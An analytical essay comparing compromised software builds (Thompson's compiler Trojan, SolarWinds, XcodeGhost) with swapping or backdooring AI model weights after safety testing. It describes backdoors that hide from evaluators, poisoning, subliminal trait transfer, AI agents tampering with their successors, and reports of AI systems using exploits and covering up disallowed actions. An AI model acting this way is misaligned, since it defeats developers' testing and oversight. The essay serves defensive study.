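# Compromised Software Builds as Precedents for Swapping an AI Model After Its Safety Tests

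## How software and AI models get from review to release

Post-evaluation substitution means replacing or altering an AI model after its developer has tested it, either before or while it serves users. An AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training sets. The weights and the code that runs them determine how the model behaves. The developer tests the weights for dangerous abilities and bad conduct, uses the results to decide whether to release them, and then puts a copy into service. If somebody changes that copy after the tests, the results no longer describe the model people are using.

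Software has a longer record of a related failure. Programmers review and approve a program as text, which a machine then translates into the file that users run. Attackers have repeatedly inserted code into this file that did not appear in the text. How much we can learn about AI models from these attacks depends on how companies make the two products and at which stages anyone inspects them.

### From source code to a running program

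A program starts as source code, text that people can read. In a well-run project, a programmer proposes a change, at least one other person reviews it, and the approved change goes into a shared store that keeps every version. An automatic process called the build then turns the source code into a binary, the machine-readable program. Most builds also pull in dependencies, ready-made components from other projects. Automated tests run on the result. The developer then packages the binary, signs it and publishes it through an app store, a package registry or a download page. The machines, tools and accounts used to build and publish software make up the build pipeline.

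Signing relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds one word or a terabyte. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain secret key approved a file with a certain hash. The user's computer recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and can refuse a file that fails. Signing protects a file only against later changes, so a binary that somebody corrupted during the build still goes out with a valid signature.

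Much of the vocabulary for these steps comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for supply-chain security, now at version 1.2. In SLSA, "source" covers only what people directly wrote or reviewed. A ZIP file of source code counts as a package, because some process made it from something else and could have added to it. The specification marks nine points, lettered A to I, where a threat can enter, from a dishonest producer to careless use. Its example for point D is an attacker who published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from the purported source code. For point G, it cites a researcher who ran mirrors (copies) of several popular package registries and could have served malicious packages from them.

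Source review helps users only if the program they run came from the reviewed source, and users can seldom tell. The Reproducible Builds project points out that anyone may inspect open-source code, but most software arrives already compiled, with no way to confirm that it matches the code. The build question is whether the product came only from the inputs that people reviewed. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* defines a build threat as the potential to add behavior to a product without changing its source code, or to build it from a source, dependency or process that the producer did not intend.

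SLSA's main remedy is provenance, a record of which system built a package, by what process and from which inputs. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist, and forging it is trivial. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform whose build steps cannot access the signing keys, which guards against tampering during the build. Another remedy is to repeat the build on independent machines and compare the results bit for bit. This works only for software with a reproducible build.

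### From training data to a deployed model

Developers produce a model's weights by running training code on training data, rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes this process. Developers first collect and filter the data. They then pre-train a base model with broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, they shape the base model for its intended use, typically alternating between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then combine the model with content filters, tools and a chat interface, and deploy the whole system. They continue to update it after deployment, often by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

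Training code saves checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights at one point in training, so one model name can cover many different files. An unusually clear example is the September 2026 system card (the document that reports a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published by their developer, Anthropic. The company tested several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, and based its final judgment of risk on the production release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Unless the card notes otherwise, the scores come from the final snapshots. Several scores on biological and chemical weapons, however, come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. The final weights went into both products. Fable 5.1, for general access, has extra safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them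 for vetted users, so the two can respond differently to the same request even though their weights are identical.

Before serving a model, developers often convert its weights into a form that takes fewer computing resources to run. Quantization, for instance, stores each number with fewer bits. The converted file has a different hash from the original, so if the tests came before the conversion, comparing hashes cannot show that the deployed file came from the tested one.

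This process raises the question of whether the released version is the same one that was tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which versions of a model they tested and whether any was identical to the deployed one. A developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions earns full credit only if it estimates how far their capabilities differ from the deployed model's. The standard's stated reason is that earlier snapshots may show substantially different, and often lesser, capabilities. Its sample answer identifies each version by a name and a timestamp and lists one as identical to the public release, but includes no hash, so a reader would have to take that claim on trust.

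### Where the checks fall

| Stage | Software release | AI model release |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Source code, dependencies | Training data, training code |
| Check on the inputs | People read the changes | Automatic filters sort data too large for people to read |
| Transformation | Build, usually minutes or hours | Pre-training and post-training, weeks or months |
| Result | Binary | Checkpoints, one of which becomes the release candidate |
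| Check on the result | Automated tests of expected functions | Evaluations of capabilities, safety and conduct |
| Preparation for use | Packaging | Quantization or other conversion; joining to filters and serving code |
| Seal | Signature on the package | Hash or signature on the weights, if the developer makes one |
| Delivery | Registry, app store or download page | Access through a company's servers, or downloadable weights |
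| Afterwards | New versions by the same route | Further fine-tuning, new checkpoints |

Software and AI models go through fairly similar stages before release, but the main checks come at different points. Software reviewers concentrate on the source code that goes into the build, since it is the only form of a program that people can read easily. Model weights have no readable form, so AI evaluators mostly test what comes out of training. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the insides of neural networks, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted toward research that is useful to safety work now or will be within about 18 months. Part of that research concerns white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's internal activity directly. Neither this nor black-box methods, which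 rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, are equivalent to reading a program line by line. Lindsey expects black-box methods to catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Judged by which check fails, the closest AI counterpart to a corrupted software build is a model swapped after evaluation. An intruder who tampers with a build does so after the source review, so the reviewers have approved code that no longer matches the program, and the remaining tests mostly cover whether the program does its job. Swapping a model after evaluation similarly means that the main check was done on something other than what users receive. Corrupted training is a looser match, although it occupies the same row of the table as a corrupted build, because the evaluators still examine the tampered weights and may or may not find the fault. Replacing a finished binary also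 gets around the source review, but the replacement won't have a valid signature unless the intruder holds the signing key.

Part of an AI release is ordinary software, and the precedents from compromised software builds apply to it directly. In a February 2026 account of its research on hidden behavior in language models, Microsoft describes a model as a combination of weights and the code that runs them, both of which can be tampered with. Malicious code inside a model file is malware, and malware scanners are the first defense against it. The comparison with software builds needs more care when applied to the weights.

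### Two files that differ in one number

Suppose a model has just two weights, 0.50 and −0.20. It takes two numbers as input, multiplies each by the matching weight, adds the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum is above zero and "no" otherwise. A second file holds 0.51 in place of 0.50. The two files' SHA-256 hashes will look unrelated, differing on average in half of their 256 bits, but the models will still give the same output for many inputs. For (1, 2), the sums are 0.10 and 0.11, so both output "yes". For (1, 3), they are −0.10 and −0.09, so both output "no". With positive inputs, the models disagree only when the second number is between about 2.5 and 2.55 times the first. The input (100, 252) is in that range, and the original model's sum is −0.4 ("no") while the altered model's is 0.6 ("yes"). A test with a thousand inputs, none of them in that range, would give both files the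 same score.

Someone can exploit such a gap deliberately by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under conditions they chose. In a language model, the condition may be a particular phrase in the user's request. According to Microsoft, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so ordinary testing tends to miss them. However, a fragment of the trigger phrase is often enough to set off the behavior. Microsoft used this and other traces to build a scanner, which it evaluated on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the model files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response.

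Comparing hashes would reveal that the file had been altered, whatever was hidden in it. But the comparison can't distinguish sabotage from a harmless conversion, which also changes the hash, and a matching hash doesn't show that the weights are safe. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that a reference hash obtained through the same untrusted channel as the file confirms only that the file is the one the channel supplied.

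The reference must therefore be held by someone the attacker does not control. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a 2023 proposal for a public trust that would license training data, has the trust give a hash of the final weights to the company hosting the model, which checks the developer's file against it. The paper acknowledges that this fails when developers run models on their own hardware. The trust would then have to send questions to the deployed model and check that its answer probabilities match those of a reference copy within some tolerance. The trust can do little if nobody outside the developer can access the final weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes a cryptographic method in which a developer publishes test results tied to a hash of the weights. A user can later demand proof that a particular answer came from those same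 weights, which stay secret.

### What counts as a swap, and who could carry one out

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), define a model swap attack as one in which the attacker trains a separate, poisoned model and then replaces the legitimate weights with it. Their definition does not specify when the replacement happens. If it happened before the evaluations, the evaluators would at least be testing the compromised weights. In post-evaluation substitution, it happens after the evaluations, and the term also covers alterations that leave most of the file unchanged. *AttestLLM* (2025), a system for checking models that run on users' own devices, distinguishes full from partial replacement but calls both "model replacement attacks".

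An attacker can still alter or replace a model after launch. *PublicCheck* (2022) names three stages at which someone could compromise a deployed model: its transfer to the cloud, its storage there, and the service that answers users' queries. At the third stage, an attacker may not need to change the weight file. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* notes that a host can point its service at another model that behaves enough like the original.

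Poisoning training data is a different attack from swapping a model. Someone plants material in the data so that the model learns the unwanted behavior during training, before any evaluation starts. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safety guardrails. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Better tests can help against poisoning, but comparing the tested file with the shipped file can't, because both contain the fault. Better tests wouldn't reveal a later swap, since they would still run on clean weights, but a trustworthy hash comparison would. Banerjee and Aarne therefore favor checksums (hashes used for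 this purpose) and signed checkpoints as the defense against swaps, though they treat poisoned data as the primary threat.

Crude damage to a model's weights is easier to notice than a swap. Inspecting the weights will reveal if many have been set to zero, and adding random noise makes the model's error jump above the values that developers log with each checkpoint. An attacker who trains a whole replacement model can avoid both signs.

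To swap a model, an attacker needs access to its weights or to the systems that serve them, which limits who could do it. Insiders already have that access. Junior engineers work directly on training pipelines and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne are also wary of executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. Outsiders have to break in or recruit an employee, and recruitment makes it hard to separate outsiders from insiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, given their budgets and their record of operations against industrial systems. They also list terrorist organizations, but expect them to manage only rudimentary attacks such as poisoning public datasets, which would not let them replace a file inside a developer's systems.

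The newest potential attacker is an AI agent with access to the pipeline. Developers already use models to write code and intend to use them to automate AI research, so a model with goals of its own could try to tamper with its successor. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time probably lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but expected that to change in the near future. By December 2026, Lindsey was reporting that Claude and other AI systems had used exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. An agent that moves checkpoints or edits the serving configuration as part of its work has the same access as an employee in that job, but access rules that cover only staff don't apply to it.

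## Thompson's demonstration that reviewed source code can yield an altered program

The compiler translates source code into a binary, which is the central step of a build. Someone who alters the compiler can therefore put things into binaries that reviewers of the source never see. Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell (1974), described this danger in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* after examining Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. They pointed out that recompiling a program from source removes a trap door hidden in an ordinary binary, but a trap door in the compiler can survive even a complete recompilation of the system.

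Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, built a working example of the attack and made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. The printed version is Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Thompson credits the idea to an Air Force document that he remembered reading but could no longer find. His example proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often anyone has used it.

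### The three stages of the lecture

Thompson starts with the puzzle of writing a program that outputs an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program usually stores most of its text inside itself as data and uses that data twice. An English sentence can do the same: *Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Following the instruction reproduces the sentence. Thompson needed two properties of these programs. Other programs can easily write them, and they can include any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest.

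The second stage concerns compilers that compile themselves. The C compiler is itself a C program, so an older version has to compile each new one. C uses short codes for characters that can't be printed, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose the compiler's developers want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. If they use `\v` in the compiler's source, the existing compiler rejects it as an unknown code. So they write 11, compile, and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with `\v`, because the installed binary already holds the value. The number 11 no longer appears anywhere in the compiler's source, yet every later compiler inherits it. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program that he had seen.

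In the third stage he used the same effect for an attack. He first altered the compiler to recognize the source code of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and miscompile it. The resulting `login` accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this alteration, so he added a second one, a self-reproducing program that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. Once he had compiled the altered source and installed the result, he could restore the original source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get a compiler that contained both alterations and miscompiled `login` again.

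### The original code and its use at Bell Labs

Thompson remarked at a conference in March 2023 that nobody had ever asked him for the code. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, saw the recording and asked him for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) published the code with a line-by-line commentary and ran it on an emulated copy of Unix from the 1970s. He rebuilt the compiler and `login` from clean sources, then logged in to the administrator's account with the secret password.

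The code is short, at 99 lines plus a 20-line script. It checks each line of source as the compiler reads it and adds text when it meets certain lines. Cox had expected it to work on the compiler's internal representation instead. The code adds nothing when a user asks to see the compiler's intermediate text, which would have exposed the additions. The altered compiler is 12,918 bytes, about a fifth larger than the clean one at 10,724. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, based on the file dates and the version of Unix it needs. Cox then wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler, and it also survived a rebuild from clean source.

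The people involved gave differing accounts of what happened after the altered compiler left Thompson's own machine. Cox concludes from many tellings that a Bell Labs group known as PWB copied the compiler, that the group's `login` program was then corrupted, and that the compiler went no further. The earliest accounts are two messages from November 1982, which Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, retrieved from an archive. In one, Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator on Unix, wrote that the Trojan lasted several months, until someone happened to copy a clean binary from another system. In the other, John Mashey, who used the PWB machines, wrote that it was discovered because the binary's list of functions included a name that never appeared in the source. Mashey thought Thompson had been "lazy" to put the extra code in its own function, and that nobody would have noticed it otherwise.

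In a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Douglas McIlroy was impressed that the PWB group had found the Trojan without looking for it. Thompson replied that a bug had made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it, and that they had played with it until the self-copying broke. He wasn't sure they ever realized what was going on. John Linderman recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the compiler's functions, possibly because of the extra byte, and found the one that was missing from the source.

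These versions disagree about how much PWB understood, but in most of them the clue was in the binary, which either contained a name that the source lacked or changed size when it should have stayed the same. A more careful attacker would have left neither clue, and the version Cox ran no longer has the bug that made the binary grow. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, records an old rumor that the corrupted `login` escaped to another company and let someone in under the name "kt". Cox rejects the rumor. Thompson says it could not have happened, and the code accepts the secret password only for accounts that already exist.

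### Is source review really useless?

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects you from untrusted code. The second claim is right if it means that source review alone is not enough. Reviewers can't find a change that isn't in the source code, and reading the compiler's source doesn't help, because that is clean too. Recompiling everything doesn't help either if it is done with the corrupted compiler.

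But the attack had more weak points than the lecture suggests. Someone had to install the first corrupted binary, so restricting who could replace the compiler would have stopped the attack at the outset. The Trojan also searched the source code for particular lines, so a programmer who rewrote one of them could have accidentally disabled it. Circumstances also helped the attack. Mashey recalled that C was changing so quickly that an old compiler could seldom compile the newest compiler's source, so groups had to take the new binary as well.

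Nobody can follow the second half of the moral, according to David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral dissertation on the attack. On a web page about that work, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, he observes that everyone in the modern world has to trust others. He saw the real problem as the lack of a practical way to verify independently that a compiler's binary matched its source.

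### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), presents a way to counter Thompson's attack. The idea came from Henry Spencer, who had described it in a few sentences and never pursued it. Wheeler worked it out in detail, proved formally that it works under stated assumptions, and tried it on real compilers.

It relies on the fact that when two sound compilers compile the same source, the resulting binaries should behave the same way even if they aren't identical. For example, if the source is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2, the two binaries will probably differ, but both will print 4. If the source is itself a compiler, the two binaries will again differ, but when they compile the same source, their outputs should be identical, bit for bit.

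An annotation to an online copy of Thompson's lecture gives a small example of how to check a suspect compiler, B, using its published source code, S, and a different compiler from elsewhere, A. The check takes three compilations.

| Compiler that runs | Source | Result | If B hides a self-copying Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | S | X | X contains the Trojan |
| A | S | Y | Y is clean, but differs from X anyway because A generates different instructions |
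| Y | S | Z | Z is clean, so it differs from X |

If B is clean, B and Y are two translations of the same source, so X and Z should be identical. Comparing X with Y would not reveal tampering, since they would differ even if everyone were honest. Wheeler's procedure compares Z with B. For an honest compiler that can reproduce itself exactly, B and X are the same file, so the two comparisons agree. Comparing Z with B is a little stricter, because it also catches a Trojan in B that corrupts other programs without copying itself into new compilers.

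The method requires that A can compile S and gives its constructs the meaning that S relies on. The compiler that S describes must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. Cox ran into a trivial failure of this kind when two copies of Thompson's rigged compiler differed because each binary contained the name of the file it came from. The machine that runs the check, the tool that compares the files and the copy of S must also be sound.

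Compiler A can be slow, produce code for another type of processor, or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this check. Wheeler stresses that the defender picks A, possibly after the attack, and can repeat the check with other compilers. To stay hidden, an attacker must have corrupted all of them in matching ways. If the makers of B built it with another compiler, such as an older version of B, the procedure starts from the source of that parent compiler instead.

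A match shows that B corresponds to S, which makes reading S worthwhile again, but it doesn't show that S is harmless. The check also wouldn't typically catch unwelcome behavior that the compiler's maker intended. Wheeler's example is a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. A mismatch may only mean that somebody has lost track of a setting or a library version, so it makes sense to check first that B's stated build process reproduces B.

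Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler containing a deliberate Trojan, which the method exposed. The first public use by anyone else that Wheeler knows of was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got the same binary every time. Wheeler welcomes this result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three distributions share many components and all used a version of GCC.

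### Starting from a seed small enough to read

Another defense is to avoid inheriting a compiler of unexplained origin, which the Go project partly does. According to Cox, its developers always build the Go compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to version 1.4, which was a C program. Anyone can repeat the whole chain, and no compiler has to compile itself, so a Trojan that exists only in a Go binary would not survive the rebuild. The C compiler at the start of the chain must still be trusted.

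Janneke (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, announced that more than 22,000 packages in GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, now trace back to a program of 357 bytes. This program, hex0, turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into the bytes they stand for. Its own source is a list of such digits with comments, so a person can check it against the binary by hand. According to the GNU Guix manual, this equivalence entitles the project to count the 357 bytes as source. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to a simple compiler that can build GNU Mes. Mes leads to TinyCC, another small C compiler, and from there the chain reaches GCC.

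Guix still needed more than the 357-byte seed. To run the first steps, it relied on a ready-made driver program of about 25 MiB, some 73,000 times the size of the seed. The chain covered only Intel-type processors, and Janneke listed the Linux kernel among the remaining tasks. Thompson had warned that an attacker could also work at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor. Neither a small seed nor a second compiler removes a fault in hardware that all the builds share. Wheeler regards the two defenses as complementary. Bootstrapping reduces the number of binaries that people must trust without checking, and diverse double-compiling can check the ones that remain.

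### Infections in the wild

Attackers have used development tools to spread malicious code, though mostly by cruder means than Thompson's. In 2009 a virus infected installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows, and the programs that people compiled with them. When one of those programs ran on another Delphi developer's computer, it could infect that installation too. This is fairly close to Thompson's self-copying step, although the virus spread from machine to machine instead of hiding in successive versions of one compiler.

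XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, reached far more users and didn't copy itself. The attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone and Mac software. The counterfeit added malicious code to whatever the developers built, and the apps went through Apple's App Store under their real makers' names. Wheeler cites the security firm FireEye's estimate that more than 4,000 apps were affected, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2. Reviewing the apps' source code wouldn't have revealed the malicious code, but comparing the hash or signature of the Xcode copy with Apple's would have exposed the counterfeit before anyone built anything with it.

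Wheeler's page collects a few more cases. In an operation that Kaspersky Lab disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in developers' copies of Visual Studio so that it included a tampered library in their programs. The targets included at least three gaming companies. Octopus Scanner, which researchers described in 2020, infected projects in the NetBeans programming tool and spread through what those projects built. The page's only report of a malicious compiler that reinfected itself, as Thompson's did, is one programmer's recollection online. In that account, a former graduate student had rigged a university's compiler, and recompiling it from source failed to remove the Trojan. This is thin evidence that the full attack has been used outside a demonstration. It may be rare because attackers seldom need it. Cox notes that almost nobody checks whether distributed binaries match their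 source, so attackers have much easier options.

### What carries over to AI models

Thompson's first effect, in which clean input yields an altered product, concerns the build question and applies to model weights with little adjustment. Even if a developer reviews the training code and filters the data, a corrupted underlying library or compiler can still change the resulting weights.

Thompson's attack is a poor match for post-evaluation substitution. Testers and users of his `login` program would have had the same corrupted file, with the same hash. Tests would probably have missed the backdoor, because the program behaved correctly for every password except one. In both respects, the attack resembles a backdoor trained into a model before the evaluation. It is relevant to model swaps mainly because it could corrupt the tools meant to detect them. The program that hashes a model's weights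 is also compiled, and a corrupted version could report the expected hash for any file. Running the check on separate machines, with software from a different source, guards against this for the same reason that using a second compiler does.

The self-copying step may have a counterpart wherever models help make their successors. Banerjee and Aarne worry that AI agents could tamper with the next model's training. They also describe a less conspicuous route through synthetic data, text written by other models that developers increasingly use for training. A compromised model could use this data to pass on what they call a secret loyalty, a disposition to work for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They present this as a risk to prepare for and cite no case of it.

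Research on subliminal learning suggests that synthetic data may not be easier to police than a compiler binary, even though people and filters can read it. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training on such data often raises related traits as well as the teacher's own. A developer who tested the student only for the trait they suspected might therefore miss others that had transferred.

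Banerjee and Aarne note that subliminal learning works only if the teacher and student come from the same base model. A successor pre-trained from scratch should therefore not be affected, but a later version that starts from the same base could be. This is why they want developers to record which model generated each sample and to be most suspicious of data from the model they are training.

The effect also appears to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on small open models, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one series, the teacher model favored wolves. The student's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time before training, 50.4% after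 training at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the transfer disappeared.

It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Students trained under a prompt naming ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in 1% or less when the prompt named Qwen, the model's real identity. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. I am wary of extending that conclusion to the largest models.

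The original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how that service trains models.

Subliminal learning is also just one possible channel. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned training samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. A model that writes training code has a more direct route, which doesn't depend on a shared base model, although human reviewers can at least read the code. None of these channels is as reliable as the version of Thompson's code that Cox ran, without the growth bug, which copies the Trojan exactly into each new compiler. The number-sequence experiments cover a single step from teacher to student, and a trait that passes on only statistically could fade over several generations.

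No counterpart of diverse double-compiling appears to exist for weights. The method works because a compiler's source fixes what the compiler should do, so compiling it by two independent routes must produce the same file. Training data and code don't fix a model's behavior this way. If a developer replaced a suspect teacher model with one from another company, the new teacher would generate different data, and the student would turn out different even if neither teacher had been tampered with. Ordinary training runs are also not deterministic, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. Training replay could remove that obstacle, but a replay that reused the suspect teacher's data would also reproduce anything the teacher had passed on through it.

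Developers can still apply diverse double-compiling to the compilers their training software depends on, if they have the source code and can make the builds deterministic. For the models, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and use the models to check each other's work. This uses diversity as Wheeler's method does, but without its exact comparison. Two models without backdoors will often disagree, so a disagreement is weak evidence of tampering, and a backdoor that stays dormant during the check causes no disagreement.

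## Intruders in build and release systems: SolarWinds and Codecov

Thompson corrupted a compiler so that clean source code would produce an altered program. The intruders who broke into SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, got the same result without changing the compiler. They replaced one source file on a build server just before the compiler read it, then restored the original. Seven weeks after that attack became public, somebody altered a finished script that another company, Codecov, was distributing to its customers. Neither attack changed the source code that reviewers saw. A hash comparison exposed the change at Codecov, but one would not have helped SolarWinds's customers, because the company had signed and published the altered program itself.

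### How the backdoor got into Orion

The intruders targeted Orion, which many large companies and US government agencies use to monitor and manage their networks. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Four months later, *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, also from SolarWinds, reported that the intruders had persistent access to the company's development environment and internal systems, including email, for at least nine months before October 2019, which means they were inside by about January 2019. SolarWinds never established how they got in. The three explanations it considered most likely were an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, and tricking an employee.

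In October 2019 the intruders made a trial run by adding harmless test code to SolarWinds' software. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (2020) describes the additions as empty classes, which are containers for code with nothing in them. The security news site Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds shipped the test code to customers in that month's update, and apparently nobody noticed. On February 20, 2020, the intruders began inserting a working backdoor, now known as SUNBURST, which went out in versions that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. The intruders removed it from the company's systems in June.

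A program called SUNSPOT inserted the backdoor. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, studied a copy from a build server and reported in *SUNSPOT* that the program checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running and, if so, whether it was building Orion. When it was, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor. The compiler built the substitute into Orion, and SUNSPOT restored the original file when the build ended.

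Many of SUNSPOT's precautions were meant to prevent build failures, which would have sent SolarWinds's developers looking for the cause. Before swapping out a file, SUNSPOT hashed it and compared the result with an expected value. If a developer had edited the file, the hashes would have differed and SUNSPOT would have left it alone. Its operators could also tell it to finish any swap in progress before stopping, so that it never left a file half-altered.

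### Why source review, build logs and the signature raised no alarm

SolarWinds found that the intruders had not modified its source repository, which is what code reviewers read. The altered file existed only on the build server, and only while a build was running. Someone who inspected that server's source folder before and after every build would have found the correct file both times. The same trick could defeat a check on model weights that hashes only the stored file. An intruder could swap the weights just before a server loads them and then restore the stored file, so the check has to cover the copy that the server loads.

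The build logs looked normal too. Compilers print warnings about questionable code, and a new warning in a familiar file might have made a developer curious. According to CrowdStrike, the intruders used standard instructions to turn warnings off before their added code and back on after it.

SolarWinds signed Orion's files after compiling them, when the backdoor was already inside, so the attackers didn't need to steal a key or forge a signature. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the publisher, but a signature doesn't show that the signed content is safe. Microsoft notes that the signature made it easier for the malicious code to carry out privileged actions and stay inconspicuous. A signed record of the build's inputs could have been just as misleading, because the build system would have listed the correct version of the source code without detecting that one file had changed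 before it reached the compiler.

An AI developer that signs its weights at the end of the pipeline would be in the same position. If the signing system accepts any file from an authorized machine, whoever controls that machine can get a genuine signature for the wrong weights. For the signature to confirm that the weights are the ones that were tested, as well as who published them, the system would have to compare the file's hash with the one the evaluators recorded and sign only if they match.

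### Did SolarWinds test the altered builds?

The SolarWinds case would closely resemble swapping a model after its safety tests if the company tested clean builds and shipped altered ones. If it tested the altered builds, the case is more like a model that already contains a backdoor when its evaluators receive it.

The evidence favors the second reading. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, listed two release candidates of Orion version 2020.2 among the affected versions, along with the final release. A release candidate is a build prepared for a last round of testing, so the backdoor was present in builds meant mainly for testing. SolarWinds mentioned what its testers ran in neither of its two investigation updates, so we can only infer that they tested backdoored builds. But SUNSPOT worked during compilation, so any test of a program from a hijacked build was a test of the altered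 version.

The backdoor's design suggests the same thing. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) reports that the backdoor looked up its computer's network domain name and shut down if the name contained any of 15 strings, including "solarwinds", "test", "swdev.local" and "lab.brno". The three analysts worked at FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack, and suspect that the strings refer to SolarWinds's internal domains. The backdoor also stayed dormant until its file was at least 12 to 14 days old and paused whenever it found certain analysis tools running.

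In *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Pearce (2021) judges that many of these features were probably meant to keep SolarWinds's developers from detecting the backdoor. The features also made the backdoor harder to detect in a laboratory. The intruders would have had much less reason to include them if the altered builds had never run on SolarWinds's own machines.

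SolarWinds's tests therefore probably ran on altered builds and passed, because Orion worked normally and the backdoor stayed inactive. SolarWinds shipped the same program it tested, so the failure concerned the build question, not the identity question. For AI developers, this makes SolarWinds a better precedent for tampering during training than for a swap after testing.

The SolarWinds attack is also a warning about testing. To catch SUNBURST, the company's testers might have needed to run Orion for more than two weeks on a machine with no trace of the company's name. Model weights respond only to their input, so they cannot look up a domain name or a file's age by themselves. But that input often includes the date and a system prompt that describes the setting, and a model that can run commands could check what kind of machine it is on. Somebody who planted a backdoor in a model could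 make it depend on such clues, much as SUNBURST's designers did. Evaluators could make their tests look as much like ordinary use as possible, including the dates and the system prompts.

### Who received the update, and how FireEye exposed it

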